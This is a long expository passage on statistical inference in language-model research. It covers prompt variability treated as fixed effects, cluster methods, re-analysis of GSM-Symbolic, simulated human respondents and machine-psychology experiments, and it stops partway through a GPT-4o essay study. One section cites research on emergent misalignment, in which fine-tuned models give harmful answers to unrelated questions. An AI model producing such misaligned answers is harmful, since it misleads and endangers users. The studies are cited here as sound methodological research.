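In 1973 Herbert Clark described the same problem in psychology experiments, with words in place of prompts, and called it the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. For example, psychologists who want to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs might show 20 nouns and 20 verbs to 50 people, then use a test that treats the people as the only source of chance variation. A significant result supports a conclusion about how other people would respond to those 40 words. If several of the nouns happen to be unusually familiar, another 50 people will recognise them faster too, so the study could replicate many times without showing anything about nouns in general.

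A *fixed effect* is a factor whose particular values the conclusion is about, such as two drugs in a trial. A *random effect* is a factor whose values stand for a larger population, as the 50 people do. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) describes Clark's fallacy as treating language materials as fixed when the claim requires them to be random. This can lead to false positive claims about language that depend on the particular items in the study.

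Prompts are language materials too. Suppose polite and blunt wordings both get yes answers 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between wordings in each style. Politeness therefore has no average effect. If the shares are normally distributed, a test that ignores differences between wordings gives a significant result this often:

| Wordings per style | Answers per wording | Studies with p < 0.05 |
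|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 51% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 76% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 92% |
| 10 | 20 | 14% |

Collecting more answers makes the error more common, because the test can then detect smaller differences between the two wordings the researcher happened to pick. Most of the significant results correctly show a difference between those wordings, but they become false positives when the researcher reports them as an effect of politeness.

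A related error is to treat one answer as typical of a prompt. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, compare this error to the fixed-effect fallacy. Many studies of prompting collect only one answer per prompt, so they cannot separate the prompt's effect from random variation between answers. Collecting more answers per prompt addresses this error, but Clark's argument implies a need for more prompts.

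### How much prompts, models and repeated answers contribute

To measure the contribution of each source, Haase and colleagues gave 12 models a standard creativity task, which was to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and collected 100 answers for every pairing of model and prompt, or 12,000 in all. An automated scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and they averaged these ratings within each answer. They also counted the ideas. They then split the variance of each outcome among its sources:

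| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated answers | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The third row measures how much the effect of a prompt depends on the model. For instance, xAI's Grok 4.1 ranked first for originality when the prompt told it that it was the most creative person on the planet, but as low as 11th with other prompts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with every prompt. A comparison of models that uses only one prompt can therefore produce a different winner when it is repeated with another.

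These percentages do not show how much ordinary rewording matters. Five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies, such as assigning a creative persona or telling the model to avoid generic ideas. Another four made minor changes to the basic prompt, such as rephrasing it or adding spelling errors, and scored about the same as the basic prompt for originality, so most of the 36.4% must come from the strategies. The share for repeated answers also depends on the outcome measured. Averaging the ratings within each answer removes much of the randomness in originality, and some models listed more than 150 ideas in a single answer.

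Haase and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompts' share of the variance in originality. They calculated it by resampling answers within each pairing of model and prompt, so it applies to these ten prompts and 12 models and doesn't show how much the share would change with ten other prompts. A variance estimated from ten values is very imprecise. If the values come from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the variance runs from about half the estimate to more than three times it.

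The shares can still help researchers plan a study. Suppose a researcher collects 100 answers to a single prompt to estimate one model's average over prompts like these. By these estimates, randomness in the answers would account for only 0.2% of the error variance for originality and 2% for the number of ideas. The choice of prompt would account for the rest, even though prompts alone explain 4.2% of the variance in the number of ideas.

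### Averaging, mixed models and the cluster bootstrap

*Aggregation* is the simplest way to handle clusters. The researcher averages the answers within each cluster and treats each average as a single observation. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times in each of ten wordings, and the percentages of yes answers are 33, 38, 43, 46, 49, 51, 54, 57, 62 and 67. Their mean is 50% and their standard deviation is 10.5 points, so the standard error is 10.5/√10, or 3.3 points. With only ten values, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, so it runs from 42.5% to 57.5%. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give a narrower interval, from 46.9% to 53.1%.

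The same ten shares also give an estimate of σ_b. Sampling 100 answers per wording adds about 5 points of noise to each share. Removing that noise from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of about 9 points among the true shares.

To compare two styles, the researcher can write each question in both styles and average the differences. Suppose the 400 answers in the worked example came from ten such pairs, with 20 answers to each prompt. Suppose also that the average difference is again 12 points and the true difference varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 10. The expected standard error is then about 5.8 points. The p-value would be about 0.07 instead of 0.016, so the evidence is weaker, but it supports a much broader claim.

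Aggregation is most suitable when the clusters are equal in size and the variation within them is of no interest. Lin notes that it is then mathematically equivalent to more elaborate methods, and warns against dismissing it for being simple.

A *mixed model* analyses the individual answers and represents each source of variation with its own term:

score = β₀ + β₁ × condition + u(wording) + v(item) + error

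The condition is a fixed effect, coded 0 or 1, so β₁ is the average difference between the conditions. The terms u and v are random effects, which allow some wordings and items to have higher scores than others. Mixed models are useful where aggregation works badly, for example when several wordings are crossed with several items, when the clusters differ in size, or when the analysis has to adjust for a property of each item. For yes/no scores, the left side of the equation becomes the logarithm of the odds of a yes.

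The model above assumes that the effect of the condition is the same for every wording and item. If it varies, the researcher should add *random slopes*, which let β₁ differ between clusters. Without them, the standard error may be much too small. Estimating these variances requires a reasonable number of clusters, and Lin suggests 20 or more when the clusters are models.

A *cluster bootstrap* works like the ordinary bootstrap, except that the researcher draws whole clusters with replacement and keeps all the answers in each. This preserves whatever correlation exists within clusters, so the researcher doesn't have to describe it with a formula. But the method needs a fair number of clusters. With ten equal clusters, its simplest version gives an interval for the mean that is about 18% narrower than the one from aggregation. Lin treats the cluster bootstrap as a check on other methods and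 advises against relying on it when there are few clusters.

When several models answer the same questions, Lin recommends calculating the difference between the models' scores on each question and analysing those differences. This removes variation in difficulty between questions. It also makes the questions the sample, and a study may have hundreds of questions but only two or three models.

The choice of unit can greatly change the width of a confidence interval. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studies models that give harmful answers to unrelated questions after further training on a narrow set of bad advice. The study uses the prompt rather than the single answer as the unit of inference. In one experiment, 27.7% of 2,100 answers to 83 prompts were misaligned, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating all 2,100 answers as independent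 would give an interval from 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide.

### The re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic

GSM-Symbolic is a test of mathematical reasoning that Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2025. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school maths problems, into templates. They filled in each template 50 times with new names and numbers, producing 5,000 variants. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the variants than on the original 100 problems, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning abilities.

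Variants of one template form a cluster because they share the same story and the same steps. Długosz and colleagues tested 20 of the models again, all with openly available weights and fewer than 30 billion parameters. For each model they fitted

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × variant + u(template)

where "variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and u(template) allows for differences in difficulty. They refitted it to 2,000 bootstrap samples of whole templates. Because the samples contain different templates, the results also reflect any variation in the drop from one template to another, which the equation itself leaves out.

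The difference between originals and variants was significant for 8 of the 20 models, before any correction for running 20 tests. With a single fit for each model and no bootstrap, it was significant for two more, but one of those two fits was degenerate.

The re-analysis weakens the claim of a general decline, but the other 12 models may still have done worse on the variants than on the originals. The original set has only 100 problems. If a model answers each one once and gets 80% right, the standard error of that score is 4 points. Comparing each problem with its own variants reduces the error somewhat, but the test could still easily miss a drop of two or three points.

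Chance is unlikely to make 25 models get worse together, but they all took the same test, so a peculiarity of its problems could lower many scores at once. Długosz and colleagues found one such peculiarity in the variants, which contain larger numbers than the originals, with a gap of up to 12 percentage points between the cumulative distributions. Their p < 0.001 for this gap adds little, because both sets of problems are completely known and the difference can be observed directly. After they added the size of the numbers to their equation, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

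They also changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt. For five of the eight models, the difference was not significant in any of four alternative formats, two in ordinary language and two that asked for Python code. A study using only one of those formats could have reached a different conclusion about the same models and problems.

### One trained model is a single case

A random seed determines a model's starting weights and usually the order of its training data, so repeating the training with a different seed produces a different model. All the answers from one trained model come from the same seed, so even a million of them cannot show how much another training run would differ.

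If a claim covers M independently trained models whose true averages have a standard deviation of σ_m, the variance of the overall average has an additional term, σ_m²/M. With one model, this term is σ_m², no matter how many prompts and answers the study includes.

Some projects have repeated training to measure this variation. The MultiBERTs project trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. Researchers can use these copies to check whether a finding holds for the training procedure in general or only for one trained model. The project also introduced a bootstrap that resamples both training runs and test items. PolyPythias provides ten training runs at each of five sizes for Pythia, a family of small text-generating models. Most runs followed a similar course, but a few were outliers, and a researcher who had trained only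 one model could not have known whether it was one of them.

Training a leading commercial model 25 times would be far too expensive, so researchers usually compare different models instead. These models are not a random sample from any population, and they are not fully independent of one another. The 12 models that Haase and colleagues tested came from eight developers and included three from OpenAI and two versions of the same Qwen model from Alibaba. Models from one developer may share training data and methods, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models.

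Lin advises treating results as essentially descriptive when a study has fewer than five independent models. A researcher can then report that an effect appeared in three named models, with an interval for each, but should not give a p-value for a claim about language models in general.

Nadaf's experiment combined 83 prompts with three training runs, all starting from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The prompts support some generalisation to similar questions, and the three runs provide a limited check on the randomness of the further training. The study provides no evidence about other starting models, as Nadaf acknowledges.

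### Agents that interact

Copies of one model can also stop being independent observations during a study. In some simulations, researchers create many *agents*, each a copy of the model with its own instructions and memory, and let them exchange messages. An agent's answers then depend partly on what the others wrote.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested the effect of such conversations. They ran groups of eight agents with the same Qwen model, system prompt and settings. The agents had to divide a budget, and each received one of two private briefs that favoured different priorities. Agents in the interaction condition talked in pairs for 30 rounds, while those in the control condition received the same briefs but did not talk.

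Before and after this stage, every agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire that had nothing to do with the budget. An agent's drift was the sum of the absolute changes in its five trait scores:

drift = Σ |score after − score before|

Zheng and colleagues averaged the drift of the eight agents in each run and treated the run as the unit of analysis. For each of two budget scenarios, they compared eight runs with interaction to five runs without it:

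| Scenario | Average drift with interaction | Average drift without | Exact p-value, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community grant | 1.68 | 0.76 | 0.0008 |
| Workplace transition | 1.63 | 0.71 | 0.0039 |

The p-values come from a permutation test that goes through all 1,287 ways of labelling 8 of the 13 runs as the interaction group. In the community-grant scenario, all eight interaction runs had more drift than any control run, and no other labelling gives a difference as large, so p = 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In the other scenario, five labellings give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so p = 5/1,287, or 0.0039.

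An analysis that counts agents instead of runs has 64 observations in one group and 40 in the other. The estimated differences are the same, but the p-values fall below 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The evidence here is strong with either unit, but if the difference were smaller, the choice of unit could determine whether the result was significant.

The results show that interaction changed the agents' answers, but they are weaker evidence that it made the agents' drift scores correlated. The estimated intraclass correlations in the interaction runs were −0.08 and 0.03, both close to zero. The highest estimate, 0.13, came from control runs, in which the agents never talked. These estimates are imprecise because each rests on only five or eight runs, and a measure of total drift can miss agents that move in the same direction. The main reason to count each run once is that the design let the agents influence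 one another, so the researchers could not assume that the agents' results were independent.

Some of the drift may not depend on other agents. In a further condition, each agent wrote private reflections alone, with about as many requests to the model as in the social condition. This produced about three quarters of the additional drift seen with interaction. The remaining difference between the social and solo conditions was not significant in either scenario (p = 0.14 and 0.39). A long history of its own text may therefore be enough to change much of what an agent answers.

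Zheng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to large social simulations, some with up to a million agents. Intervals calculated from the posts and comments inside one simulation describe variation within that run. To measure how much the outcome varies from run to run, researchers have to run the whole simulation several times. Zheng and colleagues used three runs per condition in each scenario when they tested five other models. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value was 0.10, and adding agents to each run could not have lowered it.

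## Why a result on simulated respondents is not a result about people

Researchers can ask a language model to answer a question as a particular person. The prompt might describe a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio and then give a survey question or a scenario from a psychology experiment. A model prompted this way is a *simulated respondent*, and researchers often call a set of its answers a silicon sample. A *digital twin* is a more detailed simulated respondent, prompted with one real person's interview transcript or earlier survey answers.

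*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea of the silicon sample to the study by Argyle and collaborators that Cummins later re-examined. Interest grew quickly because simulated respondents are cheap and fast and don't tire of long questionnaires. To run an experiment, a researcher gives one version of a scenario to half the simulated respondents and another to the rest, then computes a p-value as if people had answered.

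### What the sample contains

Suppose a researcher has D descriptions of people, and x_d is the full prompt with description d. The simulated survey estimates the average share of yes answers over those prompts:

θ_model = (1/D) Σ_d θ(m, x_d, g)

A human survey estimates θ_human, the share of people in some population who would say yes. A researcher who simulates the survey can draw the descriptions given to the model at random from census records, so that their ages, sexes and incomes match the population's. The result then generalises to this model's answers to other descriptions from the same records, but none of the people in those records has answered the question. Adding 500 more descriptions of farmers would make the estimate of the model's answers to such descriptions more precise, but would add no information from farmers.

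Even if a researcher randomly assigns the two versions of a scenario, a significant difference is only an effect on the model's answers. To treat it as an effect on people, the researcher needs evidence that connects the model's answers to people's.

### Bias and sampling error

The error of a simulated survey has two parts:

estimate − θ_human = (estimate − θ_model) + (θ_model − θ_human)

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks as the researcher collects more answers. The second is *bias*, the difference between the model's share and the human share, and more answers do not reduce it. Suppose the model answers yes 70% of the time and 58% of people would say yes. The table gives the interval for an observed share of 70%, and the typical total error (the root mean square):

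| Simulated answers | 95% interval | Typical error as an estimate of the human share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% to 79% | 12.8 points |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% | 12.1 points |
| 10,000 | 69% to 71% | 12.0 points |

None of the intervals contains the human value of 58%. The study with 10,000 answers has hardly less error than the others, although its narrow interval makes it look the most convincing. A random sample of 17 people would be about as accurate as that study.

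Using several models does not remove a bias they share. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models from four families answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys. The six models' averaged estimate of the share of a country's people who chose an answer was off by 19.9 percentage points on average. About 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six. Disagreement between models was therefore only a moderately good sign of a bad estimate. When Zerhoudi paired an estimate clearly off by more than 10 points with one clearly within 10 points, the models disagreed more about the bad one 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

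Some of the bias cancels when a researcher compares two groups. If the models overstate support for a policy by 12 points in both Germany and Japan, the estimated difference between the countries is still correct. Zerhoudi found that 65% of the shared error was the same in every country and so cancelled, but the average error for differences between countries was still 16.6 points. Of 14,388 such comparisons, 20% were clearly within 10 points of the human difference and 32% were clearly not. The data were too imprecise to classify the rest.

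### Studies in which models reproduced human effects

The case for simulated respondents rests mostly on replications of published experiments. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026), GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. A similar project on media research, *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), reproduced the direction and significance of 84 of 111 main effects (76%), but only 27% of interactions.

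In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on national samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects. They had GPT-4 answer as simulated Americans and calculated each effect from its answers. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

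These results show that model answers contain information about how people respond to experiments. However, simulated effects can correlate highly with human effects and still be the wrong size, and in both Cui and colleagues' and Hewitt and colleagues' studies they were too large on average.

Hoq and Weninger examined effect size more closely in a single experiment. Their 522 human participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, either with or without a credibility label from an AI system. Three models then rated the same headlines as simulated versions of the participants. The labels had a significant effect in the same direction for the people and all three models. They accounted for about 0.3% of the variance in the human ratings, compared with 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 0.1% for a small Gemma model and 16.8% for a small Llama model. Judged only by direction and significance,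 all three models replicated the experiment, even though the Llama effect was more than 50 times as large as the human effect when measured by share of variance.

### Why matching a known effect does not validate a new one

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a common practice called *validate-then-simulate*. The researcher shows that a model matches human results in some studies, then relies on the model alone in a related study. Hullman and colleagues call this practice heuristic because it has no statistical guarantee. They consider it useful for exploring ideas but unsuitable for confirming hypotheses.

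Replication rates usually count only the effects that people showed, so they leave out effects that appear only in the model's answers. Hullman and colleagues report that the models in Cui and colleagues' study reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also gave significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in the human data. Suppose one model had both rates and was tested on 100 new hypotheses, 30 of which are true of people. It would give significant results for about 24 of the true hypotheses and 58 of the false ones. Only about 29% of its significant results would be true of people, which is no better than picking hypotheses at random.

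This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic. Each of the two rates is the highest across models, so they may come from different models, and some of the human studies probably missed real effects. But a high false-positive rate is expected, because two prompts nearly always have different output distributions, and a test with enough answers will detect the difference. Low temperatures make this worse, since they leave little variation between answers and lead to overestimated effect sizes, as *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found.

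The model's training data may also include the published results of famous experiments. If so, its success on them is weak evidence that it will be accurate on new ones. Some of the studies in Hewitt and colleagues' archive were published after GPT-4's training data ended, which makes their evidence stronger than most. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between models and people, in which the Hewitt study was the only one to compare the model's predictions for new scenarios with human predictions.

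A model with small errors can still misestimate an effect if its errors are related to the variable under study. Suppose a model overestimates conservatives' charitable donations by $2 and underestimates liberals' by $2. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is wrong by $4. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and collaborators in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but 95% intervals from a regression on its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

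Simulated surveys are prone to exaggerating the differences between groups, because the prompt gives the model little to go on except group membership. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models treated demographic identity as more predictive of attitudes than it is among real respondents.

A model can match the total for every question without producing realistic respondents. If half of a population supports policy A and the same half supports policy B, a model that assigned the two opinions independently would get both totals right, but only 25% of its respondents would support both policies instead of 50%. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compared whole sets of answers in two surveys. No model covered the range of real respondents as well as a human sample did. Under the main settings, every model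 did worse than a baseline that sampled each question's answer independently.

### Small changes of wording

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a close match with human answers holds when the questions change. Dillion and collaborators had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the model did well because similar text was common in its training data. They changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios so that the text stayed similar but the meaning changed. For example, a person who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did so "to shave him".

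Researchers randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, ten times each. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. Its developers had said it could simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words.

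| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35). GPT-4o mini rated both campaigns above 3.8.

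The correlations for the original scenarios are less impressive than they look. People rated 16 of the 30 acts as clearly good and 14 as clearly bad, so a rater who gave every good act +4 and every bad act −4 would also have a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages. Human ratings of the original and reworded scenarios had a correlation of 0.54, so a model that matched people perfectly on the originals and ignored every change of wording would score 0.54 on the reworded ones. Llama and Centaur did only slightly better, and the two OpenAI models did slightly worse.

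Schröder and colleagues chose changes that they expected to mislead the models, so the results don't show how often simulated respondents fail on ordinary questions. All four models are now old, and newer ones may distinguish "shave" from "shame". The experiment is still strong evidence against validate-then-simulate, because a researcher who had checked these models on the original 30 scenarios would have found an almost perfect match and had no warning that they would fail on the reworded ones.

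### Correcting the model's answers with human data

In *statistical calibration*, a researcher collects some human answers and uses them to correct for the model's errors. Hullman and colleagues describe several versions, including prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends for correcting LLM judges.

Suppose a researcher surveys 200 randomly chosen people, and 59% say yes. The researcher then prompts a model with a description of each of these people, and the model answers yes for 71% of them. The model also answers yes for 70% of another 10,000 descriptions from the same population. The corrected estimate is

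human share − λ × (model share for the 200 − model share for the 10,000)

With λ = 1, this is 59 − (71 − 70) = 58%. The model's answers suggest that the 200 people lean slightly more towards yes than the population does, so the formula lowers their share by a point. The model's bias of about 12 points is in both bracketed terms, so it cancels. With λ = 1, the formula is equivalent to subtracting the 12-point error measured on the 200 people from the model's 70%.

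The researcher chooses λ to make the standard error as small as possible. The best value depends on how well the model predicts individual people's answers. If the correlation between predicted and real answers is 0.3, the best λ is about 0.32. The estimate is then 58.7%, with a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 3.5 points for the 200 people alone. Using λ = 1 would raise the standard error to 4.0 points, which is worse than ignoring the model.

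The next table shows how many people a researcher would need to survey to get the same precision without a model:

| Correlation between predicted and real answers | 200 people plus 10,000 simulated answers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 people |
| 0.3 | 219 people |
| 0.5 | 265 people |
| 0.7 | 385 people |
| 0.9 | 971 people |

Adding simulated answers to human ones has helped little in practice. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and collaborators that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. For a simple average, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of simulated decisions would make the data equivalent to only about 11,400 human decisions. Another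 study, which used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys, gained up to 14%.

Calibration can work with an inaccurate model, but the human sample and the descriptions must come from the same population or be reweighted to match. If the 200 people are all psychology students, the method corrects the model towards psychology students' answers. The model also must not have been trained on the answers in the study. The human sample has to be large enough to measure the model's error reliably, and Hullman and colleagues point out that such a sample may be enough to answer the question without the model.

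A researcher with no human data from the target population can try a correction estimated from other populations. Zerhoudi estimated the models' bias on each question from seven countries and subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points, which is still too large for most surveys.

### When a simulated experiment can estimate a human effect

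Companies often run *A/B tests*, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, ask when a model's answers can replace the users' behaviour. They borrow a theory from medicine, where a trial may measure blood pressure as a *surrogate* for strokes, which take years to occur. Let W be the version, X the user's characteristics, Y the user's real behaviour and Y* the model's answer for that user. Their method requires two conditions:

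- *Surrogacy*: among users with the same X and Y*, the version makes no further difference to Y.
- *Comparability*: the relationship between Y and the pair (X, Y*) is the same in the human data used for calibration as in the simulated experiment, and the human data cover the same range of X and Y*.

If both hold, the researcher can use human data to learn the average behaviour for each combination of characteristics and model answer:

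μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*]

The researcher then applies μ to the simulated answers, and the human effect is the difference between the averages for the two versions:

τ = E[μ(X, Y*) | W = 1] − E[μ(X, Y*) | W = 0]

The model's answers don't have to match people's. If the model always predicts ten times too many clicks, μ corrects for that. But surrogacy fails if the new version affects people in a way the model's answers don't reflect. Suppose a redesigned web page takes two seconds longer to load. The delay makes real users leave, but it doesn't change the answers of a model that reads only the page's text.

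Random variation between answers can also weaken the correction. If the random variance of a single answer is four times the variance of the useful signal, a linear correction recovers only 20% of the human effect, according to Persson and colleagues' formula. Averaging ten answers for each user raises this to 71%.

They tried the method on headline tests from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. In 417 of these tests, one headline was a question and the other was not. Questions reduced the share of visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's predictions, averaged over ten answers per headline, gave a reduction of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect. The simulated effect was too small here, but simulated effects were too large in the replication studies, so researchers can't correct them by shrinking them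 all by a standard amount.

After calibration with a flexible machine-learning method, the estimate was 0.079 points. Persson and colleagues conclude that calibration closed the gap, because the remaining difference from the human effect was not statistically significant (t = 1.2). This is weak evidence, since a 95% interval for the remaining difference runs from slightly below zero to almost the size of the human effect.

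Researchers can partly test surrogacy on past experiments by fitting μ on some of the human data and checking, separately for each version, whether its predictions for the remaining people are right on average. A clear failure counts against surrogacy, provided μ is well estimated. Passing the test does not establish that surrogacy will hold for a new treatment. A correction that works for changes of headline may fail for a change of photograph, and researchers can find out only by showing the photograph to people. Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would save the most, in experiments unlike any already run on people.

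Simulated respondents can still help researchers decide which experiments to run. A health agency with 20 draft messages might use a model to choose five for a human trial. Hullman and colleagues call this *simulate-then-validate*. In four simulated experiments they cite, the model predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 human effects, and both mistakes were on smaller effects. The agency may therefore discard a message that would have worked slightly better, but its final claim will be based on people's answers.

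## From a difference in answers to a psychological cause

Some researchers run psychology experiments on language models to learn about the models themselves, with no claim about people. They call this work *machine psychology*. A typical study finds that a model's answers differ significantly between two prompts, and concludes that the model has a bias, a drive or some other property that psychologists first described in humans. That conclusion contains five separate claims:

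1. The two output distributions differ.
2. The change of prompt caused the difference.
3. The feature that the researcher meant to change caused it, and not some other feature of the wording.
4. A particular process in the model produced the effect.
5. That process is similar enough to a human one to deserve the same name.

A significance test tests whether the distributions differ. Experimental control, such as using a fresh conversation for every request and mixing the order of the prompts, lets the researcher conclude that the prompt caused the difference. Neither establishes the claims about the feature, the process and the name, however many answers the researcher collects.

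### A model told that it is drunk

*LLMs on Drugs* (Doudkin, 2025) gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, 100 multiple-choice science questions under each of five prompts. Four prompts included a sentence telling the model it was on a drug, and the fifth was a sober control. Every prompt also told the model to finish with the word "Answer" and a letter. A program looked for the letter and counted the answer as wrong if it found none. The p-values are for the difference in the number of correct answers between each drug prompt and the control. The last column follows from the other counts.

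| Prompt | Correct out of 100 | p-value | No letter | Correct among answers with a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45 | – | 21 | 57% |
| Cannabis | 30 | 0.041 | 38 | 48% |
| Cocaine | 21 | 0.0005 | 55 | 47% |
| LSD | 19 | 0.0001 | 53 | 40% |
| Alcohol | 10 | 0.00000003 | 60 | 25% |

The p-value for alcohol leaves almost no doubt that the two prompts produce different scores. But most of the drop came from responses that gave no answer letter, so the p-value doesn't show that the model reasons badly when a prompt says it is drunk. If the answers with a letter had stayed 57% correct, the extra missing letters alone would have lowered the alcohol score from 45 to 23, which is 22 of the 35 lost points. By the same calculation, missing letters account for 65% to 81% of the drop under the other three drugs. Doudkin gives the same explanation, and found that the model often began to reason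 correctly but never produced a letter. A limit of 300 tokens per response may have cut some answers short.

Among answers that gave a letter, accuracy was still lower under alcohol than in the control (p ≈ 0.001), while the gaps for the other drugs were not significant. Even the alcohol result does not isolate an effect on reasoning, because the 40 questions answered with a letter under alcohol may have been harder than the 79 answered with one in the control.

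It is also uncertain which feature of the alcohol prompt caused the drop. The prompt called for a loose, conversational style, which might have broken the answer format even without any mention of alcohol. A sixth prompt that called for only that style would have helped to separate the two effects.

### Meehl's distinction

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, set out the general problem in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967). He distinguished a *statistical hypothesis*, which is about the values of parameters in a population, from the *substantive theory* that leads a researcher to expect those values. "The yes share is higher under prompt A than under prompt B" is a statistical hypothesis. "Politeness makes the model more eager to please" is a substantive theory. The two are connected by an argument of this form:

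theory + auxiliary assumptions → statistical hypothesis

Two of the auxiliary assumptions here are that prompt A differs from prompt B only in politeness and that the share of yes answers measures eagerness to please. Even if the hypothesis is true, the theory may be false, because other theories may predict the same result. If the hypothesis is false, the reason may be a false auxiliary assumption rather than a false theory.

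Meehl also noticed the paradox that more precise measurements make it harder for a theory in physics to pass a test but easier for a theory in psychology. Theories in physics often predict an exact value, while most theories in psychology predict only that one group will score higher than another. Meehl thought that two groups almost never have exactly the same average, so with enough data a test will nearly always find a difference, and a theory with no truth in it has about an even chance of having predicted the direction. The problem is worse with language models because two prompts nearly always have different output distributions and extra answers cost little.

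Bayes' rule shows how little a correct direction can be worth:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the theory is true) / P(result if it is false)

Suppose a researcher gives a theory a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If the theory is true, the share of yes answers will certainly be higher under prompt A, but if it is false, the share will still be higher half the time. Finding a higher share then doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. Another 10,000 answers would make the researcher more certain about the direction of the difference, but would not raise the theory's chance above 33%. To raise it further, the researcher needs a result that would be unlikely if the theory were false.

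### The essay experiment with GPT-4o

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o for a well-known human pattern. When researchers induce people to write an essay against their own opinion, they often move towards the view they defended. The shift is larger, or occurs only, when people believe they chose freely to write the essay. Psychologists call the procedure *induced compliance*. The leading explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs, which they can relieve by changing a belief. According to a rival account, self-perception theory, people infer their opinions from observing their own behaviour.

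In the first study, GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution, and then rated Putin. The researchers ran 50 conversations of each kind through the ChatGPT website. The second study had 900 conversations, 150 for each of six prompts, and compared letting the model choose which essay to write with telling it which one to write.

In all the Putin prompts, the researchers said they were preparing materials for a future study and wanted essays that presented Putin as either a good or a bad leader. In the Choice prompt for a pro-Putin essay, they told the model, "You can freely choose which type of essay to write." They added that they already had a few anti-Putin essays and needed more pro-Putin ones, and asked the model to argue that Putin was either a good or a bad leader. In the No-Choice prompt, they told the model that it "must write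 a pro-Putin essay", asked it to argue that he was a good leader, and ended, "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

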